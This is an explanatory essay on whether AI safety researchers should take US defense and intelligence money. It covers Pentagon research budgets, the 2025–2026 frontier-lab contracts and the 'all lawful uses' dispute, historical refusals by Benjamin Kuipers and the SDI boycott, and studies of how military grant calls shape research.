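# Should AI Safety Researchers Take Defense and Intelligence Money?

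## What defense money is and what the dispute is about

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. A large part of it is alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Philanthropists and AI companies have paid for most safety research. The American military and intelligence agencies also pay for some of it, and since 2025 the military has held contracts with frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models and employ many safety researchers. People in the field disagree, often sharply, about whether to accept such money, partly because "defense money" covers very different arrangements.

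### Who pays, and for what

The US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, is by far the largest payer. The government has also called it the Department of War since September 2025. It accounted for half of all federal research and development spending in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Within the Pentagon, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research. Its basic research is meant to discover new scientific phenomena and explore their possible uses in defense, according to *Defense Research Sciences*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal budgets and contracts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the intelligence agencies.

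The money takes two main forms, research grants and product contracts. A research grant pays someone to produce knowledge, which the researcher usually publishes. Universities are the typical recipients, and some rely heavily on this money. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a critical study of Pentagon grant calls, puts the Pentagon's share of Carnegie Mellon University's research funding at 42%. By default, Carnegie Mellon requires that this money come without limits on publication, but it allows exceptions. A product contract pays someone to build, adapt or supply a system for the buyer's own use, and nobody else has to see the result.

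An argument that holds for grants may not hold for contracts, and vice versa. A researcher who turns down a grant withholds labor from a project whose results anyone, including the military, could have read anyway, while a company that turns down a contract withholds a working system. A company that signs a contract must also agree with the buyer on what the system may do. That question rarely arises with a published paper, which has no terms of use.

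### Research money in the Pentagon's budget

The Pentagon sorts its research and development spending into eight categories by type of work. The National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022) reprints the official definitions of the three that matter here.

Category 6.1, basic research, is the study of fundamental phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". Under the second half of the definition, which people quote less often, the work must lie in fields related to long-term national security needs, and it may lead to better military capabilities in areas such as surveillance, guidance and tracking. Category 6.2, applied research, is study directed at a recognized need, in practice a general military one, but it does not include developing a particular system. In category 6.3, advanced technology development, engineers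 build components into prototypes and test them in field experiments or simulations, to prove that a technology works before anyone makes hardware for service use. The remaining categories cover later prototypes, full development, upgrades to systems in the field, software pilots and management.

The amounts below come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's budget table for research, development, test and evaluation. Percentages are shares of the RDT&E total.

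| Category | Fiscal year 2025, actual | Fiscal year 2026, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | $2.7 billion (1.9%) | $2.4 billion (1.6%) |
| 6.2 Applied research | $6.2 billion (4.3%) | $7.2 billion (4.9%) |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | $9.8 billion (6.8%) | $12.1 billion (8.3%) |
| Whole account | $143.3 billion | $144.9 billion |

(The 2026 column leaves out $65.5 billion that Congress added through a separate law in 2025.)

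The kind of research university laboratories do is therefore a small part of the account. More than a third of the 2025 money went to upgrading systems that the military already fields or has approved for production. The share for basic research may shrink. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $343.7 billion for fiscal year 2027, more than double the 2025 figure, with basic research down to $2.1 billion, or 0.6%. The request included $54.6 billion in a single prototype line for a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly all of it outside the regular annual appropriations. The Army had $17 million for basic research in AI and machine learning in 2026 and asked for nothing under that heading for 2027, although it may have moved the work to another line.

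Many academics treat 6.1 money as morally safer than 6.2 money, a distinction that Widder and colleagues reject. The codes also don't distinguish grants from contracts very well. The Pentagon paid for its first agreement with OpenAI, which was not a grant, from this same research and development account.

### The agreements of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the awards were to develop "agentic AI workflows" for warfighting, intelligence and office work. In these workflows, a model carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself.

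The Pentagon may pay a company much less than an agreement's ceiling. HigherGov's record of OpenAI's agreement, last updated in March 2026, shows about $2 million committed, all of it at the start, and an end date that the Pentagon has pushed back a year to June 2027. Later sums may not appear there, because the award is an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form of deal that the Pentagon favors for AI. Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's ordinary rulebook for purchases, and so are exempt from disclosure on the public spending website, as the journalist Jack Poulson has explained. For a year, the public had little information beyond press statements. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reports that OpenAI's statement mentioned analyzing acquisition data and supporting cyber defense.

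The text of the contracts came out in September 2026, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit in which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped the news outlet The Intercept. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence to fighting.

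The labs also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test datasets, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs would comment on those plans, brief officials on how their models performed and forecast where the technology was heading. Google would also lead seminars on responsible AI and report on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy staff from every company would join the military in tabletop exercises, which are games where participants talk through simulations of real situations. One stated hope was for "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

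Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the terms have engineers working in lockstep with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". Her claim goes further than the contract passages the outlet quotes, which mention intelligence and autonomous systems but not targeting. So much is redacted that it's hard to know how much further it goes. The text clearly supports her more modest point that the labs are collaborators and not just vendors.

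One item comes close to safety work. The labs agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning they would predict the dangers that the next models might bring so that the Pentagon could avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that the labs' forecasts so far have been based on little evidence and that a company reporting on the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest. The labs can help with this work because they see their next models before anyone else. But the conflict of interest is real, and it would be the same with a civilian customer such as a hospital.

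Later amendments added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions. These amendments were to bring Anthropic's models onto classified networks, and while negotiating them, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over what the Pentagon may do with the models.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Frontier labs publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do with their models. Some labs also have red lines, which are uses they refuse to allow for any customer, such as mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If a lab writes these limits into a government contract, the limits bind the government too.

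In the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services. This language, also called the "all lawful uses" clause, lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's own policy says. Defense One (2026), a defense news outlet, explained that under such a clause a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

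The clause leaves the law in place, so a developer loses protection only where its policy is stricter than the law. That difference is considerable for autonomous weapons. The main American rule on them, Directive 3000.09, is a Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it even though it is also the buyer. In June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires an update to the directive within 90 days.

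That memorandum also took the demand beyond contract wording. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with waivers of up to a year. The memorandum also rules out unlawful surveillance and makes commanders answerable for civil liberties. The government's position, then, is that restraint should come from law and the chain of command, not from a supplier. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said the quarrel with Anthropic showed that one company cannot control the military's rules.

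This argument has some merit, since few people would want a software firm to decide how a democracy fights. But the alternative is also a contract. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that deals between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, where one would expect laws or regulations. She argues that this "regulation by contract" may be poorly suited to questions like surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her criticism applies equally to a lab's red lines and to the clause that removes them.

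Anthropic refused to give up its red lines, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which bars a company's products from defense work. A federal judge overturned the designation in August 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified systems: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the Pentagon that it had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in these agreements.

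### Seven arguments

Supporters give three reasons for taking the money. First, the Pentagon spent $8.9 billion on basic and applied research in fiscal year 2025, and a small fraction of that would be a large sum for a field as small as AI safety. Second, they expect the funding to last, because Congress funds the military every year under either party, while philanthropists can lose interest and labs can change their priorities. Third, they argue that the military will use AI systems anyway, under a secretary who has written that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that researchers who work with it may be able to test and fix systems that outsiders will never see.

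Opponents worry first about militarization, meaning that the money draws researchers, students and whole institutions into serving military aims. Widder and colleagues call this "enlistment" and point to a basic research fellowship whose stated goals include training students "for the defense workforce". A second objection is that researchers propose what the funder will rank highly, so work drifts toward enemy attacks on AI systems and away from dangers that don't involve an enemy. A third is that military funding may make the public, and colleagues in other countries, less willing to trust safety researchers' warnings.

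The last objection is capability spillover, the use of safety research to make systems more powerful or more useful for purposes the researchers did not intend. For example, research that makes a weapon do what its operator wants more reliably also makes it a better weapon. This objection and the argument from access draw on the same evidence. In the June memorandum, the White House told agencies to prioritize research on "steerability", which it defined as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it will "pursue a given set of objectives". This is close to the definition of alignment research. Supporters see it as a sign that the government wants what the field knows how to make, while opponents will ask who sets the objectives.

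## Earlier refusals: Benjamin Kuipers and the missile defense boycott

Scientists refused military money long before AI safety was a field. In the late 1970s Benjamin Kuipers, a young AI researcher, decided on his own to refuse it for life. In 1985 physicists and engineers across the United States agreed to refuse money from one program, President Reagan's plan for missile defense in space. Both cases involved research grants, but Kuipers and the boycotters had different goals.

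### Kuipers's decision

Kuipers objected to military service before he objected to military funding. During the Vietnam War he applied for conscientious objector status and decided to go to jail if the draft board turned him down, according to *A Focus on Trust*, Mackenzie's profile of him for his old college's magazine. The board accepted his application. He became a Quaker in 1975 and finished a doctorate at MIT in 1977.

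His thesis was about the cognitive map, the knowledge of a place that people build up by moving around in it. A printed map puts everything into one frame of reference. Kuipers's model instead combined procedures for following a route, a network of places joined by paths, and small local maps that each had their own frame. DARPA paid for his next year of work. During that year, according to the University of Michigan's *Benjamin Kuipers*, a biographical page, he discovered that the main interest in his maps came from military agencies that wanted intelligent cruise missiles. A missile that flies a long way over land without a pilot has to work out where it is, so the interest isn't surprising. Kuipers did not want his life's work to contribute to war, and he stopped taking military money. He later explained why in an essay, *Why don't I take military funding?*

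Kuipers's unwillingness to help build missiles is a good reason to refuse money for missiles, but it doesn't explain why he refuses all other military funding too. The military also pays for sensors that detect chemical weapons and for research on artificial blood. In *Make Robots Not War*, a 2003 Village Voice article, Kuipers called quite a lot of military-funded research "valuable and virtuous". He has two reasons for refusing money for such research as well.

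One is a slippery slope he had watched colleagues go down. A researcher starts on a project that is completely fine. When the grant comes up for renewal, the program officer offers to fund the same research if the proposal uses a military example. By then the researcher has students who depend on the money, and changing an example seems harmless. At the next renewal there is less money for pure research, but the lab can keep going if it takes on some applications the military needs. The researcher then regularly visits commanders to convince them that the work will help in the field. After ten or twenty years, Kuipers said, "you have become a different person" and think of your younger self as naive.

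The story is believable because nobody in it lies or gives an order. It also roughly follows the Pentagon's budget categories, from basic research (6.1) to applied research (6.2) and beyond. Researchers could in principle take the first grant and refuse the second, but by then refusing means cutting off their students' funding. Still, the story is thin evidence, because it rests on what Kuipers saw happen to a number of colleagues, and he gave no idea of how many others took military grants for decades and never made that shift. It's also hard to test by asking people, since on his account someone who had shifted completely would feel fine about it.

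Peter Singer, who writes about robots and war, would question whether the first project is ever completely fine. He told Connecticut Public (2014) about a researcher who had a Navy contract for a baseball-playing robot and thought the work had nothing to do with war. Singer pointed out that tracking and intercepting a fly ball may have something in common with tracking and intercepting a missile. If he is right, the researcher on that first project is already doing military work without realizing it.

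Kuipers also refuses military money to show people that a computer scientist can have a successful research career without it. He told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that his refusal is a testimony, and that a testimony must be "clear and visible to be useful". This is why he refuses all military grants, including those for good purposes. If he had accepted only those, he could easily have defended the choice, but a student watching him would have learned only that he took military money, like everyone else. He doesn't condemn colleagues who take the money, or the agencies that offer it.

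### What refusing cost him

The only agency willing to fund Kuipers's research on cognitive maps wanted it for cruise missiles, so he moved to AI in medicine. He studied transcripts of kidney specialists thinking aloud about cases and noticed that they reasoned with rough values such as "high" and "low" and simple relationships between them, not with exact numbers. From this he developed QSIM, an algorithm that predicts a system's possible behaviors from that kind of rough description. Two papers from this work were among the 25 most cited in the first fifty volumes of *Artificial Intelligence*, the leading journal in the field. In the late 1980s he returned to maps, this time for robots. He chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin for four years and, by Mackenzie's count, supervised 37 doctoral students there and at Michigan.

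Kuipers lost about a decade on his original research problem, but became known for his work on another. We can't tell how much larger his lab would have been with DARPA funding.

Kuipers's example shows that such a career is possible. But a student deciding whether to copy him needs to know the odds, which are hard to judge because people whose careers ended for lack of a grant don't give lectures about it. The odds may also differ by field. Connecticut Public found in 2014 that almost all academic roboticists had taken military money at some point. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told The Village Voice that for many people "there's no alternative", because only the Pentagon pays for some kinds of technology. Kuipers could move because his broader interest, how to give computers common sense, had uses in a hospital. AI safety researchers today are in a better position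 than roboticists were, since philanthropists and AI companies already pay for most of their field.

### Who defends the country?

Another AI researcher, Joanna Bryson, makes the case for accepting such money in *Why I took military funding* (2016). She defines security as making sure that a group of people can continue to exist as a group. Deterring cautious enemies isn't enough, because some people take risks for a large prize and others because they enjoy gambling. A country is secure when even people with a taste for risk conclude that attacking it isn't worth it.

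If that's right, refusal has a free-rider problem. Kuipers could work in peace partly because other engineers built the weapons that deterred an attack. If every researcher in a democracy followed his example, less able people would have to build the country's defenses against states where researchers may not be free to refuse.

Kuipers answers as a pacifist. In his essay he argues that only nonviolent ways of resolving conflict can protect the country in the long run, because military action harms civilians and so creates new enemies. This is a serious argument about wars like the one in Iraq, which was under way at the time. It's much weaker against Bryson's point about deterrence, where weapons serve their purpose if nobody uses them. Most people aren't pacifists, and I doubt many of them would find his answer enough.

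His other two reasons still hold, however. Someone who wants a strong military can worry about a slippery slope. And his testimony that a career without military money is possible doesn't require everyone to have one, so Kuipers isn't asking for a country where no engineer will work for the military.

The Village Voice article raises a different objection, that cruise missile guidance systems reduced civilian casualties compared with earlier bombing. Supporters of defense-funded safety research similarly argue that a military with controllable AI will do less harm than one without it. Whether either argument holds depends on whether the military fights the same wars with the better weapon or finds more occasions to use it.

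### The pledge against Star Wars

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Reagan proposed spending $26 billion on it over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985). The program had an office for bringing universities and small businesses into its basic research, which began recruiting hard in the spring of 1985. The office received about three thousand inquiries and, in a briefing document, described the academic reaction as "immediate and overwhelming".

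Some academics resented having their interest advertised in this way. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a petition at the University of Illinois, and Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright wrote one at Cornell. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society. The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reported that by October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. A third of Harvard's physicists had signed. By the following year, the pledge had thousands of signatures.

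The pledge also spread beyond physics. LeBlond (1986), in *Letters*, noted that 29 atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington had promised not to apply for the money. At Berkeley, an assistant professor circulated a similar statement among computer scientists, which survives as the University of Auckland's *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. It called the program "technically dubious and politically unwise" and said that no defense could be reliable enough to protect the population from a Soviet first strike.

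Petitions attract people who already agree with them, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a telephone poll of 549 physicists picked at random from the American Physical Society's directory. Physics Today (1986) reported that opponents of SDI outnumbered supporters by nearly two to one. A rival committee in favor of the program then had about 90 signers, half of them physicists. The boycott's organizers therefore weren't a fringe, but a program that needs a few hundred willing laboratories can still find them when a third of the profession approves.

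Universities didn't ban SDI work either. Cornell's vice-president for research, Joseph Ballantyne, told Physics Today in 1985 that he saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do it. He believed some opponents had wanted to ban it from campus but backed off because a ban would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. Some critics of the program were also happy to take its money. The physicist Peter Zimmerman opposed SDI but advised friends to "do some useful physics" with the funds so the money wouldn't go to waste.

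Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the government never built the shield. The boycott doesn't deserve much of the credit. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but after the pledge it still provided billions of dollars a year. The technology was extremely difficult, and then the Soviet Union, the enemy it was meant for, collapsed. Those two facts would probably have been enough to prevent the shield from being built even without the pledge. The pledge may have made members of Congress more doubtful, but the same scientists were also writing letters and testifying that the plan wouldn't work, and it's hard to separate the effect of those public arguments from the effect of refusing money.

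### Clean hands and leverage

The organizers did hope that refusing would persuade the public and Congress to drop the program. They wrote in the pledge that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to the program and "give legitimacy" to it, just when its managers wanted prestigious universities on board to win votes in Congress. Refusal used as leverage in this way fails if Congress funds the program anyway, and the signers will then have given up grants and gained nothing.

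Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who connected living rat neurons to robots, refused military funding because he cared about his own part in the matter. He told The Village Voice that he didn't want the military to have "any credit for something I have accomplished". He knew the Pentagon could still read his papers and use what was in them, but that didn't undermine his reason for refusing. Kuipers also began with his own part, deciding that his life's work shouldn't contribute to war. He hopes his testimony will influence other researchers too, but he isn't trying to stop a missile from being built.

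This matters for the replaceability argument, the claim that refusing changes little because someone else will do the work. Potter can accept that claim and still refuse. The SDI signers couldn't ignore it, but they had a partial answer because they were withholding their reputations. A little-known laboratory could do the same experiments, but it couldn't give Congress the impression that the country's best physicists supported the plan.

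A boycott also needs many participants to have leverage, so its supporters press their colleagues to join. The signers pledged to "encourage others to join us". In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had once run DARPA, shared their worries about SDI but urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research and pressuring colleagues. This objection doesn't apply to Kuipers, who asks nothing of anyone else.

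Refusing money gives the most leverage when the other side can get the refuser back. The signers objected to one program, and Congress could satisfy them by canceling SDI. They could still take other Pentagon money, including from the Strategic Computing Program, which was applying AI to weapons in the same years. No change in Pentagon policy short of disarmament would satisfy Kuipers, so officials have no reason to bargain with him. For the same reason, it matters whether the researchers who left Google over its classified contract had terms on which they would have stayed.

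Refusers may also come back without winning any concessions. After the Second World War some physicists left atomic weapons work, and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the program, expected them to return. He later said that after about six months of freedom "their feet began to itch" and almost all of them went back into government research, "because it was just too exciting". Groves had an interest in telling it that way. But a boycott has to last until politicians give in, and the people boycotting interesting, well-funded work are the ones who would most enjoy doing it.

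## What sixteen years of Pentagon grant calls ask of researchers

The slippery slope Kuipers describes begins with a private conversation between a researcher and a program officer, which outsiders can't check. But the Pentagon publishes its grant calls, in which an agency describes the research it hopes to fund and invites proposals. Widder and colleagues studied the calls from late 2007 to late 2023, and their study provides stronger evidence for the militarization argument than Kuipers's memories of his colleagues.

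### How they chose what to read

They started with 46,175 calls from the federal government's public grants database. Of these, 9,292 came from the Pentagon, and 7,187 documents remained after they kept only the PDF files. That was too many to read closely, so they used software to decide where to look. A search engine let them find words and filter by agency and date. A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year, which revealed the programs the Pentagon reissues regularly. They also built a topic model, which sorts passages into themes by the words they contain.

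They picked three recurring programs that the Pentagon classes as basic research. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) sets new topics each year, mostly in science and engineering. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship funds individual professors, and the Minerva Research Initiative funds social science. They also searched DARPA's calls for the term "AI", found 101 results from 2010 to 2023, and discussed some that explicitly mentioned use in battle.

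This is a good way to learn how officials describe the research they want, but it can't show how common any theme is. Widder and colleagues say they meant their examples to open lines of inquiry, and they don't report what share of the calls mention combat. The DARPA part is even more selective because its calls were chosen for being about the battlefield.

### The Vannevar Bush fellowship

Widder and colleagues found that even calls for basic research reward applicants for military relevance. Their main example is the Vannevar Bush fellowship. Each of the nine fellows in the 2022 class would receive up to $3 million over five years, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Announces 2022 Class for Science Research Fellowship*.

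The Office of Naval Research (ONR) manages the program. Its *Class of 2024 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship (VBFF) Program* (2023) asks for "blue sky" research that might overturn a discipline or create a new one. Only one of the five objectives it lists is about research. The others are to train students for the defense workforce, build long-term relationships with university researchers, acquaint them and their students with the Pentagon's problems, and increase the number of experts the Pentagon can call on. ONR expects fellows and students to take part in program activities, which may include visits to military laboratories, and it may encourage fellows to serve on advisory boards.

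The scoring rules list scientific merit first, then the applicant's qualifications, the "potential relationship of the proposed research to the DoD mission", and cost. A mathematician with a brilliant idea but nothing to say about defense would therefore be at a disadvantage. In Kuipers's story, the military example came in when the first grant was up for renewal, but applicants for this fellowship need one from the start.

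The same rules also prevent the remaining steps in his slippery-slope argument. ONR rejects preliminary proposals that it judges to be applied research, and it considers near-term tactical improvements irrelevant to the program. A fellow can't move from theorems to field trials on this grant, although contacts made during it could lead to another grant.

Widder and colleagues misattribute one of their quotations from this program. They quote a sentence saying that brain-machine interfaces, which connect a brain to a computer, would help integrate "the warfighters and future AI agents", and they attribute it to the 2024 call. It comes from the previous one, ONR's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship (VBFF) Program* (2022). For 2024, officials changed "the warfighters" to "humans" and cut a phrase about new ways to control weapon systems. Widder and colleagues also write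 that the purpose of these interfaces shifted from helping soldiers recover from injuries to connecting them with AI, but both calls mention recovery from brain injury. These errors weaken the study's account of how the neuroscience topic changed more than they weaken its main finding, which the objectives and scoring rules support better than the misattributed sentence did.

An AI safety researcher could plausibly apply for this fellowship. Under "Networks and Artificial Intelligence", officials want new mathematics for AI that can "match or exceed human-level reasoning abilities". A few lines later, they are also interested in whether "ethical" rules of behavior can be put into robust mathematical form. Many safety researchers would like the second problem solved well before the first, but the program would fund work on either.

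### What the word "basic" is worth

In other calls for basic research, officials explicitly mention military uses. In a program for historically Black colleges and universities, the Army Research Office asked for work on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and wrote that it could support artillery targeting. Another program, on an "Internet of Battlefield Things", offered researchers a way to move from basic to applied funding.

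Widder and colleagues conclude that the distinction between basic and applied research gives academics "moral wiggle room". A researcher can write a proposal that connects a project to military needs and still think of the project as unrelated to war. They say Carnegie Mellon University's distinction between weapons and "non-weapons" research is similarly convenient. The university classified Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as "non-weapons" research because it hadn't built any weapons onto it.

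Labeling work "basic research" doesn't separate a researcher from military purposes, since the Pentagon's own definition of the term refers to national security needs. But the distinction still has some meaning, because the more general a result is, the less its sponsor's purpose determines what people eventually do with it. Lidar, for example, can help aim artillery, and it can also map forests.

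A critic can answer that the sponsor still decides which general results get produced. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, found something like this at the end of the Vietnam War. The Pentagon-funded scientists they studied saw themselves as searching for objective truth and did not think their work was closely connected to the military's immediate problems in Indochina. The Pentagon, meanwhile, had a well-run system for predicting what it would need and buying university research to match. Both views were accurate, because each project could be honest science even though a funder with a plan had chosen which projects went ahead. So funded researchers may well be right that nobody told them what to find, but that doesn't settle whether the money steers their field.

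### "One small problem"

Widder and colleagues also noticed a pattern, which they call the "one small problem" caveat, in how officials justify new research. Officials praise a technique, admit that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and ask for proposals to make it work. In a 2021 MURI call, for example, officials praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its "dramatic success" at games like chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on "problems of practical interest".

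Such a gap can last for years. In 2010 DARPA announced Mind's Eye, a program to build a camera for unmanned ground vehicles that would recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and predict what might happen next. In 2022 DARPA again asked for software to interpret images and video for military analysts, this time with a human partner helping the machine learn.

On its own, the pattern proves little about the military. Medical funders also praise a treatment, point to the patients it fails and pay for more research, and any research call needs an unsolved problem to fund. The study also includes exceptions to the pattern. In 2017 and 2018, officials described deep learning, the neural network technique behind most current AI, as having "crippling fragility", and several calls barred proposals that relied on it. By 2020, officials viewed it more favorably. In one call that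 year, they cited the success of self-driving cars, which were still in limited trials, while noting that tiny changes in conditions could easily make the same technology fail.

The pattern matters more for safety researchers because the Pentagon often lacks the thing they work on. In May 2022 DARPA asked for research on AI systems that combine machine learning with logical reasoning and come with assurances about how they will behave. Officials wrote that high levels of autonomy "remain elusive" and that trust was key to the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous systems. They expected benefits such as faster missions and soldiers kept farther from danger. A researcher who solves the trust problem makes the systems less likely to misbehave, but also removes one of the main reasons not to use them. Opponents worry about this capability spillover.

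### Who follows whom

Widder and colleagues found that the military and universities influence each other through the calls, and they describe the enlistment as mutual. In a small example, officials revising a 2013 Minerva call changed "belief formation", an ordinary term for how people come to believe things, to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then fashionable in machine learning. Minerva's calls belong to a long and much-criticized history of defense funding in social science, which the Ford School of Public Policy's *Ethical implications of defense funding in social science* (2023) traces back to the First World War.

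Broader research fashions in the calls changed in the same way. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, was prominent in MURI calls in the late 2000s. Big data and network science replaced it around 2012, and AI later became the most prominent theme. Specific techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after academics became excited about them.

This finding complicates the militarization argument. If officials ask for whatever researchers are already keen on, some military-funded research would have happened anyway, and we can't tell which from the calls alone. The finding also gives supporters some encouragement, since safety researchers who work with the Pentagon might get their own ideas into future calls. But in these examples, academics influenced the methods far more than the goals. Officials swapped one technique for another every few years and kept asking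 how the new one could serve the military. These examples offer little precedent for safety researchers who hope to change the Pentagon's goals as well as its methods.

### Did the money change the research?

A call shows what research an official hoped for, which may not be what the official got. Showing that military money changes a field requires evidence about the research that agencies paid for and the people who did it, and that evidence is scarce. CSET's *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* explains that many details of the Pentagon's research spending are classified or unpublished, and only a small fraction shows up in academic papers. Evidence is also scarce outside defense. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues note that few studies show funding causing a change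 in research direction, and that most of those cover health.

Two early alignment papers are examples of what the money has bought. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a robot that tries to serve a person's goals while still learning what they are. They thanked a DARPA program on scientific discovery and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that a robot should treat the goal its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than follow it literally. The Air Force's research office and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, supported that work.

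Neither paper is about war, and both deal with problems that safety researchers cared about for their own reasons. This is weak evidence against the strongest version of the militarization argument, that taking the money is enough to turn the work toward military ends. There are only two papers, each had several sponsors, and an acknowledgment doesn't show what the researchers promised in their proposals or what they would have written without the grant.

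Research on natural language processing offers better evidence of influence. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in the field for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Gururaja and Widder worked on both this study and the one on grant calls. Senior academics remembered a time of "patient money", when DARPA funded them without requiring particular results. One said DARPA became much more demanding under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001 and wanted performance measured every year. Some interviewees regretted the loss of support for risky ideas and linked it to the long neglect of neural networks before 2011. Many others welcomed the change because shared tests let people compare methods and drop those that were elegant but didn't work.

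*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) dates the start of this shift earlier, to the late 1980s, when DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework. Researchers began working on well-defined problems with measurable progress instead of making grand claims about intelligence. DARPA had enough money and authority to make this the norm across AI, which helped the field move from hand-written rules toward machine learning.

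So a military agency helped reshape a whole field, but not in the way opponents of the money usually fear. Scoring programs on shared data is no more military than judging them by eye, and civilian researchers everywhere now do it. The risk for AI safety is that a sponsor who wants a score every year will prefer problems that already have one. Some of the most important problems in AI safety don't yet, such as how to tell whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

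### When the money went away

The best evidence on how Pentagon funding affects researchers comes from a period when it was cut. The Pentagon was one of the largest funders of American university research from 1945 to 1970, but political pressure reduced that funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and it never fully recovered. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found that the cuts led universities to have fewer scientists, train fewer PhDs and produce less research. Young scientists who had Pentagon funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave academia, and many went into industry.

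Fewer PhDs also went to work in the defense industry. The militarization argument predicts this drop, which suggests that university grants had been supplying the defense workforce, as the Vannevar Bush fellowship aims to do today. But universities were producing fewer PhDs overall, so defense companies might have hired fewer even if the grants had never changed anyone's mind about military work. The result shows that the money trained people whom the defense industry later employed, but not that it made them more willing to work there.

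The episode is also awkward for supporters, who expect military funding to last. The funding collapsed within a few years, and young scientists who depended on it were among those hurt. The overall decline suggests that other funders did not fully make up the difference, which partly answers the question of what researchers would have done with other money.

Other sponsors distort research in different ways. *Science under Threat* (2026) studied the effects of a US government ban on certain words in grants from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. Researchers used those words less in their working papers after the ban, especially words about gender, race and the environment. The drop did not come from papers funded by the foundation, and the study interprets this as self-censorship to protect careers and future grants. Avoiding a word is easier than abandoning a topic, and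 researchers may respond differently to the fear of losing money than to the hope of getting it. Still, if researchers adjust to a sponsor that isn't funding them, a call for proposals could influence many more people than the few who win grants.

Losing government money doesn't free researchers to follow their curiosity either. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues linked grants at 22 universities to researchers' later output and looked at large, temporary cuts to federal funding in narrow fields. The affected researchers patented more and published less, and the decline was mostly in higher-quality papers. For a safety researcher who turns down a Pentagon grant, the most likely alternative may be a company, which has its own interest in what the research finds.

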